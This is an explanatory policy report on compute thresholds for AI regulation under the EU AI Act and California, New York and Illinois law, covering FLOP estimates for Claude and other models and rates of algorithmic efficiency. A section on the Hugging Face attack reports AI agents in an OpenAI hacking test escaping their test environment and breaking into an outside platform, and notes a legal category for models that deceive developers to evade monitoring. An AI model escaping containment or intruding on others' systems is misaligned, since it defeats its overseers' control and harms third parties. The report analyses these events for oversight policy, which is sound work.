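# Can training compute still show governments where dangerous AI is being developed?

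## What does training compute tell a government, and which rules use it?

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models need oversight. They set a compute threshold, and developers whose models exceed it must take certain precautions and disclose certain information to the government or the public. The rules cover large general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Lawmakers want to prevent severe harms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, or evading its developer's control.

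Nobody can test a model for such dangers before it exists, but a company knows roughly how much computation it will use to train one. For years, models trained with more computation were usually more capable, and the thresholds rely on that pattern. Developers have since changed how they build models, and it is now an open question whether officials can still use training compute to tell where dangerous AI is being developed. The answer depends first on which computation is counted.

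### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) use the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The main legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, are roughly 50,000 and 500,000 times as large.

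For a language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate. One is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values that make up the model. The other is D, the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Then

C ≈ 6ND

The six is the approximate number of operations training performs per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

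Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That puts the model well above the European threshold and well below the American ones.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models route each token through only part of the network. For these, N must be the number of parameters used for each token, which an outsider may not know.

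A second method calculates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. One worked example uses the Nvidia H100, a later chip with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and assumes that training achieves half of it. On the same assumptions, a run the size of Llama's needs about 21 million chip-hours, or about 55 days on 16,000 H100s. Being able to convert compute into machines and time is a large part of its appeal to regulators.

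Training compute also reflects the amount of training data, which a parameter count misses. Among the small models in the Commission's annex, one has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the aim is to rank models by the effort that went into them, a rule based on parameter count would put these two in the wrong order.

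### Which stages count

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection, and picks up general knowledge. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples chosen for particular tasks or styles of answering. In reinforcement learning, they have the model attempt answers or actions and reward the good ones. Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time somebody uses it after release. A single request takes very little compute compared with a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a popular model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. Inference for customers doesn't count toward the legal thresholds.

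People disagreed from the start about what compute to count from the earlier stages. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, for three reasons. The research linking compute to performance concerned pretraining. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Measuring again every time somebody adjusted a model would be impractical. But they also reported estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Those estimates weaken the case for leaving the later training stages out, and the figures for fine-tuning's share of compute described only how developers worked in 2024.

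EU law counts the cumulative compute of all activities meant to enhance a model before deployment. The European Commission reads this broadly. If a developer generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. Failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of a separate "reward model" that grades answers during reinforcement learning do not count. Nor does the compute that went into a parent model in distillation, where developers train one model on the outputs of another. A small model can therefore gain a good deal from a very large one while almost none of the large model's compute counts toward the small model's total.

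The American state laws use a shorter formula, which counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. None of the three definitions mentions synthetic data. A lawyer in Brussels and a lawyer in Sacramento could in good faith reach different totals for the same model, but because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart, the difference would rarely decide whether a law applies.

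### Why compute became the trigger

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for governing AI through compute. It argued that governments could control compute more effectively than the other two inputs to AI, data and algorithms, which people can easily copy and share. Frontier training was detectable because it took thousands of chips in buildings with heavy power and cooling needs. Because chips are physical objects, a government could keep them from a particular buyer, which it could not do with a published algorithm. Chips and the operations they perform can also be counted. Very few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines for manufacturing them, so officials have only a few places to monitor and intervene. The paper concluded that compute could help governments monitor AI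 development, steer resources and enforce rules, but warned that poorly designed measures would threaten privacy and concentrate power.

A threshold on training compute also assumes that the amount used to train a model tells an official something about the model. The evidence for this came from scaling laws, the measured relation between training compute and a model's error in predicting text it has not seen. As developers increased compute along with parameters and data, the error fell smoothly and predictably. Lower error translated less predictably into specific abilities. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* makes the reasonable reply that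 all-or-nothing performance is often what matters, as when a car either crashes or does not. On either account, more compute made a stronger model likely but did not show a regulator which dangerous skill it would have.

Training compute can be known earlier than better measures of danger. Developers book their chips and plan their runs months ahead, so they can estimate a run's compute before training begins, while tests of what a model can do have to wait until there is a model. Because large runs are expensive, a high enough threshold also spares universities and small firms, which cannot afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler argued that a third party, such as a cloud company that rents out the chips, could confirm the amount of compute without learning the developer's secrets.

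Heim and Koessler also held that compute was hard to game, since a developer who used less of it to stay under a regulatory threshold would usually get a weaker and so less risky model. They wrote that this holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", but both change over time, and they expected better algorithms to gradually weaken the link between compute and capability. They recommended using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination, and others doubted that it was useful even for that.

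European Commission officials describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but the most suitable one available now.

### The rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold in force anywhere. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which contained another, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with a threshold one-tenth of the executive order's.

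The statutes themselves are the best guide to the current rules. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of that provision as of July 2026, gives the EU threshold. The state rules are in AGORA's archive copy of the California act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states use the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same second tier for "large" frontier developers with revenues above $500 million a year.

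| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Tell the government about current and planned training; report on the security of the model's parameters; share the results of adversarial tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
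| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | As in California, but with 72 hours for incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
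| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | As in New York; large developers also undergo a yearly independent audit | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. The table uses the amended version. Illinois was the last to enact its law, in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. In Europe, companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, EUbusiness reports. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus, but kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law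 Review.

The European threshold works differently from the others in that it creates only a presumption. A model above 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, and so as posing systemic risk. Its developer can try to rebut this, for instance with benchmark results that show the model is nowhere near the front. Pointing to safeguards will not do, since the European Commission takes the view that a model with safeguards still poses the risks they address. In the other direction, the Commission can designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can also change the threshold by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and as of July 2026 the number was still 10^25. (There is a lower line as well. In its guidelines the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability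 to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties on documentation and copyright.)

The three states use a 10^26 threshold as part of their definition of a frontier model. Their statutes contain no procedure for contesting a model's inclusion or for adding a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### When a government hears, and from whom

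All four surviving laws use training compute to decide who has duties, but only one requires developers to report the compute figure to a government.

Under the EU rules, as the European Commission interprets them, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pretraining run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant figures and explaining how it was estimated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking compute for as long as the model is in service, in case later work pushes the total over the threshold. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to give a required notification. The revoked American order also gave the government early notice, because it required companies to report training that was under way or planned.

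California's act has no such notice. A frontier developer doesn't have to publish anything about a particular model until it releases the model. It must then publish a report that includes details such as the release date, the languages the model handles and its intended uses, but the report doesn't have to include compute. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An official might learn of an unreleased model from these summaries, but only after the company has begun to use it or at least to assess its use.

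New York and Illinois come somewhat closer, because a large developer may not even develop a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The regulator should therefore at least know which companies are developing these models. The statement must identify the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contacts. The regulator may also require further information, which could presumably include compute figures, but neither act obliges it to ask for them.

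In the American states, the developer adds up its own computing operations, decides whether the law covers it and files accordingly. California's legislators seem to have recognised the weakness of relying on the developer's own assessment. They told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. According to the text in AGORA, the department must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that other parties can verify. Developers can apply a compute threshold early and simply, but whether others can verify the result depends heavily on what they can see.

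*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the California model as one in which companies make disclosures and public bodies check them. Checking a declared figure is a different task from detecting a company that declared nothing. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's research service, covers both declared and undeclared training runs and treats each as a verification problem.

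A government therefore has two separate ways of learning about large-scale AI development. The first is self-reporting, where the developer states what it is training and how much compute it will use. These reports can be early and precise, and they do not depend on how the developer has arranged its hardware. But self-reporting works only for developers who are covered by the law, count their compute correctly and tell the truth.

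The second is observation from outside, of data centres, power supply and chip sales, which needs no cooperation from the developer. However, it shows computing capacity, and how that capacity is used may be hard to tell from outside. For example, a building with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, on the Commission's assumptions about speed and utilisation. The same chips could instead spend those weeks answering customers' questions or training dozens of small models. The chip count therefore gives only an upper limit on the training done there.

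Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs and also, Heim and Koessler note, computing clusters above a certain speed, whatever they used them for. Officials could have compared the declared runs with the declared clusters and asked about any large gap. The duty to report clusters ended with the order, and none of the four remaining laws in the table has replaced it.

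## Did the compute thresholds catch the strongest models of 2026?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. They fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois, though the lower European threshold probably covers them. Anthropic's strongest models probably exceed both thresholds, although the evidence for that comes from outsiders' estimates.

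### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish's statement accompanied figures from Anthropic on how well its models predict unseen text. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" than 10^26. The thread also links to McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. California counts those stages too, so his total is at least close to the total the law uses.

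He was speaking of "most of the Claude models we released this year", and he said they included models that pushed the frontier, so at least some of the important ones were under the threshold. Without that detail, the news would have been unremarkable, because Anthropic releases models in several sizes and the count gives a small, cheap model the same weight as a flagship. The largest models could still be over the threshold, and his statement doesn't cover unreleased models that Anthropic is using or testing internally.

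He gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic had counted. Some models could be above or below the line depending on the method. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong about AI hardware, replied in backslashN's thread that Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to keep pretraining the same base model and release improved versions along the way. Under California's formula, the developer must add the later training to the original run. If Anthropic counted only the new training for each version, its totals would be too low, though nothing suggests that it did. Nesov also thinks that Opus 4.8 may have been partly distilled from the larger Mythos. In that case, the European Commission would not count Mythos's compute toward Opus, and California's act does not address the point.

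According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a page on the state's law, SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic very likely qualifies through its largest models. But most of the law's duties apply only to models above that threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out. Anthropic can therefore release a Claude model below the threshold without publishing the report that SB 53 requires for a frontier model or telling the state about a safety incident involving that model. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on these models voluntarily.

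### What outsiders had estimated

Before the disclosure, Nesov had estimated that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold. His estimates draw on what it costs to run a model for customers and how much profit the company seems to make on it, which together limit how large the model can be. He had assumed 650 billion parameters in use for each token, and 120 tokens of training data per parameter. After McCandlish's statement he lowered these to about 450 billion and 60. With the formula C ≈ 6ND, the two sets of assumptions give

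before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Nesov's estimate of the total fell by a factor of four, from well above the American threshold to somewhat below it. He halved his estimate of the hardware, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to 25,000. The other factor of two comes from the precision of the arithmetic, because he had assumed that Anthropic trained with 8-bit numbers and now thinks it used 16-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about half as fast. California's act counts every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, whatever its precision, so an outsider who knows exactly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can still be wrong by a factor of two about the legal total.

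Estimates for the larger Claude models are no firmer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Mythos, quotes a guess of about 10^27 FLOP by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, based his guess on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. Nesov uses an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, which he groups with Mythos. Both figures are above the American threshold and consistent with what McCandlish disclosed.

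Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the compute used to train AI models. Its long-run trend implies about 10^27 FLOP at the time of Mythos, according to the same analysis. That agrees with Greenblatt's guess, but a trend is weak evidence about any one model and, according to the analysis, reliable compute estimates for recent models are hard to find. If the trend has held for the largest training runs, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth as much compute as those runs.

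| Model | Training compute | Where the figure comes from | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens published by Meta | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 models | About 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's assumptions, revised after the disclosure | Probably | Probably not |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | About 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working figure | Very probably | Probably |
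| Claude Mythos | About 10^27 | Greenblatt's guess from Anthropic's compute supply | Very probably | Probably |

Nesov estimated carefully, but he was working from outside the company and changed his figure by a factor of four after one sentence from it. That is far more than the 30% error that the European Commission allows developers. A regulator who relied on estimates like his would have classified the Opus 4 models as frontier models under California law, probably wrongly.

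### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put "only a few" models above 10^26 FLOP. Both totals have presumably grown since. For 2026, Nesov puts Mythos and Fable above 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below that threshold and Opus 5.0 may have been too.

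Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models were above each threshold in December 2026. Meta published the figures needed to calculate Llama's total training compute, but the leading closed developers keep theirs private. Most of the figures above 10^25 and nearly all of those above 10^26 are therefore estimates. This matters less at 10^25, because a model estimated at 7 × 10^25 would still be above the threshold if the estimate were several times too high. Near 10^26, an error of the same size can change whether a model appears to be covered.

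The total also depends on what counts as a separate model. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training rather than a model trained from scratch. If so, there are two releases above the threshold but only one large training run.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Even a model above the compute threshold may do something alarming that the law does not require anyone to report. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, according to Arnold and Llerena's analysis for the Institute for Law & AI.

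California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state anything. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that those did not trigger the law either. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials held that the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

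The obstacle was mainly how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The law recognises four kinds. Two require a death or bodily injury, either from unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters) or because the developer lost control of the model. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. According to the National Law Review, that means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nobody has reported injuries from the Hugging Face attack, or damage close to that scale.

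The remaining kind, which fits the attack better, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The attack arguably still qualified, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking and had not asked the models to escape. OpenAI could answer that breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception, and that a break-in at one company is weak evidence of a risk of mass casualties. The state's position suggests that it did not think this provision applied.

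The definition of deployment mattered less. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, which excludes internal tests. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a report on the unreleased model before the attack. But the duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment, so if the attack had met the definition of an incident, OpenAI would have had to report it even though one of the models was unreleased.

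The compute threshold could have kept the attack outside the law only if both models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and OpenAI does not publish the figures needed to check. But the answer would have made no practical difference, because even with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or none at all, the attack would not have counted as an incident under the state's interpretation.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, supports this diagnosis. It also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it added a condition that training cost more than $100 million, so its compute test was no easier to meet. But it defined an incident much more broadly, to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI might still have disputed that the risk had demonstrably increased, but it could not have relied on the absence of deaths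 or injuries. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes Governor Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 in several ways before passing it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. They excluded models below the compute threshold and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and told the Department of Technology to make yearly recommendations instead. With that power, the state might have been able to respond to a disclosure like McCandlish's without passing a new law.

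The Attorney General found another way to act on the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. This was nearly four months after OpenAI revealed its role. Such a lawsuit can punish a developer and perhaps deter others, but someone must first learn what happened.

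### What OpenAI and California want to change

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. On 21 August it became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen the act, according to Constantin. It proposed that the law cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and that developers monitor these models for potential serious incidents, meaning conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

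The Hugging Face attack closely fits that definition, which would no longer require deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But the definition would not cover a model that evaded its developer's monitoring without touching anyone else's systems. The proposal, as Constantin describes it, also still concerns "frontier models". Unless legislators changed that term too, a Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP could break into another company and its developer would still have no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in.

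The state has since carried out its own review. In September Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols, alone and together. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and is probably the California review that McCandlish cites. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services.

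The report recommends that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would also expand incident reporting, and it could cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Most of these recommendations would need legislation.

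Wider incident reporting and testing before release would address the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that the attack shows the need for better rules on sharing information, and Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The governor's announcement does not recommend a new compute threshold. Standards for "all AI companies" would presumably apply to developers however much compute they used, which would make the threshold less important. But the announcement also mentions independent oversight for "powerful AI models", and the state will need some way to decide which models those are.

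The Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, including the compute threshold, every year. Its role is to recommend changes so that "frontier model" applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". McCandlish's disclosure is direct evidence that the current definition does not achieve this for some models. The department's first recommendations are due less than a month after the disclosure. Its deadline for public comments was 1 June 2026, so the submissions it is reviewing predate both the disclosure and the attack on Hugging Face.

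## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. One likely reason is that developers now get more capability out of each operation than they did when legislators chose that number. Researchers use the term "algorithmic efficiency" for how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. It improves when developers find a better network design, a better way of adjusting the parameters during training, or better training text. The name is slightly misleading, since most researchers include improvements in the data.

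Because efficiency improves, raw FLOP are a poor way to compare models from different years. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

If efficiency triples every year, a model trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute, relative to 2024, of 2 × 10^25 × 9 = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. It should be about as capable as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. California's threshold would cover only the 2024 model.

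### How researchers measure the rate

The usual method starts from a scaling law, here in a simple form:

L = E + A × (gC)^(−α)

L is the model's loss, its error in predicting text it has not seen, and C is its training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training would remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants, and g is efficiency, set to 1 at the reference date. Doubling g lowers the loss as much as doubling C does, so the product gC is the effective compute. Researchers collect the loss and compute of models from different dates, assume that g grows by a fixed percentage a year, and find the percentage and constants that best fit the data. The growth rate of g shows how fast the compute needed to reach a given loss falls.

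Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, produced the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted scaling laws to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a yearly fall of about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The data cover only text prediction and end before developers began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

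A company can measure its own progress more directly, because it knows how much compute it used and can retrain models at will. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes how a company would probably do this. In its example, which uses invented numbers, the company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. It then uses the 2025 scaling curve to estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model. If the answer is 10^26, the new methods need about 3.3 times less compute (10^26 / (3 × 10^25)). Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

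### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. It cites the 2024 estimate, a 2025 analysis by Aaron Scher and Ho's 2026 follow-up. The figure of 60 comes from Scher, who measured what he called catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. He judged capability by benchmark scores instead of loss.

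These estimates depend heavily on which models the researcher compares. The table below uses four models with similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI scores the original GPT-4 at 125.8, Llama 3.1-405B at 127.7, Google's Gemma 3 27B at 130.7 and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 130.8, and the margins of error all overlap. GPT-4's training compute, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is an outside estimate. For the others, the formula C ≈ 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama, 2.3 × 10^24 for Gemma and about 8 × 10^23 for Phi-4.

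| Earlier model | Later model | Time between them | Fall in compute | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | 24 months | 9-fold | 3-fold |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Phi-4 (December 2024) | 21 months | 24-fold | 6-fold |
| Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) | Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | Under 8 months | 17-fold | More than 80-fold |

The rate in the last row is very high mostly because the comparison starts with Llama. Meta used more compute to train it in 2024 than OpenAI probably used for GPT-4 in 2023, for about the same score. A government worried about a dangerous capability wants to know how soon after somebody first reaches it others can reproduce it with much less compute, so comparisons that start with GPT-4 are more relevant. Even those rates depend a good deal on which later model happens to be chosen.

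The table's totals also leave out the compute that went into larger models used to train smaller ones. Google trained Gemma partly by distillation, and Microsoft trained Phi-4 partly on text that larger models had written. A developer without access to a stronger model could not have matched the results with the same compute, so catch-up rates overstate how quickly such a developer could reach the same capability alone.

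Reinforcement learning can raise benchmark scores a great deal while hardly changing how well the model predicts text. The best score on Epoch AI's index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers also began to use more inference-time compute in those months. A rate based on scores therefore counts some progress that a loss-based rate misses, and some of that progress comes from inference compute, which the training total doesn't include. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

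### What the rates mean for a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would by then need 10^25 FLOP, which is the European threshold.

| Fall per year | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Compute needed in December 2026 for what took 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
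| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | About 7 months | 3 × 10^20 FLOP |

The right-hand column starts from October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 FLOP threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model trained at that threshold in October 2023 would now take about a third of the compute set by the European threshold. If it falls tenfold a year, matching that model would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the point at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

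The bottom row is a reason to doubt that the sixtyfold rate can hold for long. A single A100 chip running at top speed could perform 3 × 10^20 operations in under two weeks, and no published result suggests that anyone can train a model of that strength with so little compute. Scher's figure may well describe a fast period of catching up, but it is a poor basis for projecting several years ahead. A fall of between threefold and tenfold a year seems more reasonable for planning, although the upper end is based partly on rumour.

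At any of these rates, a government that wants its threshold to keep covering the same capabilities has to keep lowering it. Barnett makes this point about a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

### Do small developers benefit as much as large ones?

Many innovations save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs, whereas a single yearly rate implies that the proportion is the same in every run. Davidson calls these innovations scale-dependent, and in small runs they help little or even do harm. In his hypothetical example, mixture of experts, a design that routes each token through only part of the network, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25.

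*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found the same effect in experiments. By the 2024 estimate, efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of those years from small models, they could account for a gain of less than tenfold. Other innovations described in the literature added a further gain of less than tenfold, for a combined gain of less than a hundredfold.

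They then trained models at several scales and found most of what was missing. The biggest change of the period was the move from the LSTM to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The LSTM is an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. Most of the other innovations they tested helped about equally at every size. By extrapolating to the largest runs, they could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain, most of it due to the transformer. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than people had assumed.

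This is mildly reassuring for the legal thresholds. A developer with 10^25 FLOP still trains on a large scale and should get most of the benefit of frontier methods, so the compute needed for a given capability may fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP at close to the measured rate. A developer with 10^21 FLOP gets much less from the same methods. The compute needed should therefore fall more slowly as it approaches what a small laboratory can afford, and anyone who extends the yearly rate down to that level will expect small developers to catch up too soon.

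The measured rate also depends on compute continuing to grow. In Davidson's example, the company could use its 2026 methods to train a model with only the 10^25 FLOP it had used in 2025. If that model matched what the old methods would have achieved with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain would be a factor of 2.5, compared with 3.3 in the first calculation. He thinks this bias is small for companies that measure their progress every few months, because their compute grows little in between. It could be much larger for a study that spans a decade. If an agreement held training compute constant, efficiency would probably improve more slowly than it has.

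Some evidence points the other way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured separately how much better training text and better models had improved efficiency. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

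Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement mostly worked independently. If their gains can be multiplied, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is below the bottom of Barnett's range, as one would expect if small models benefit less. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning and whatever the leading companies keep secret.

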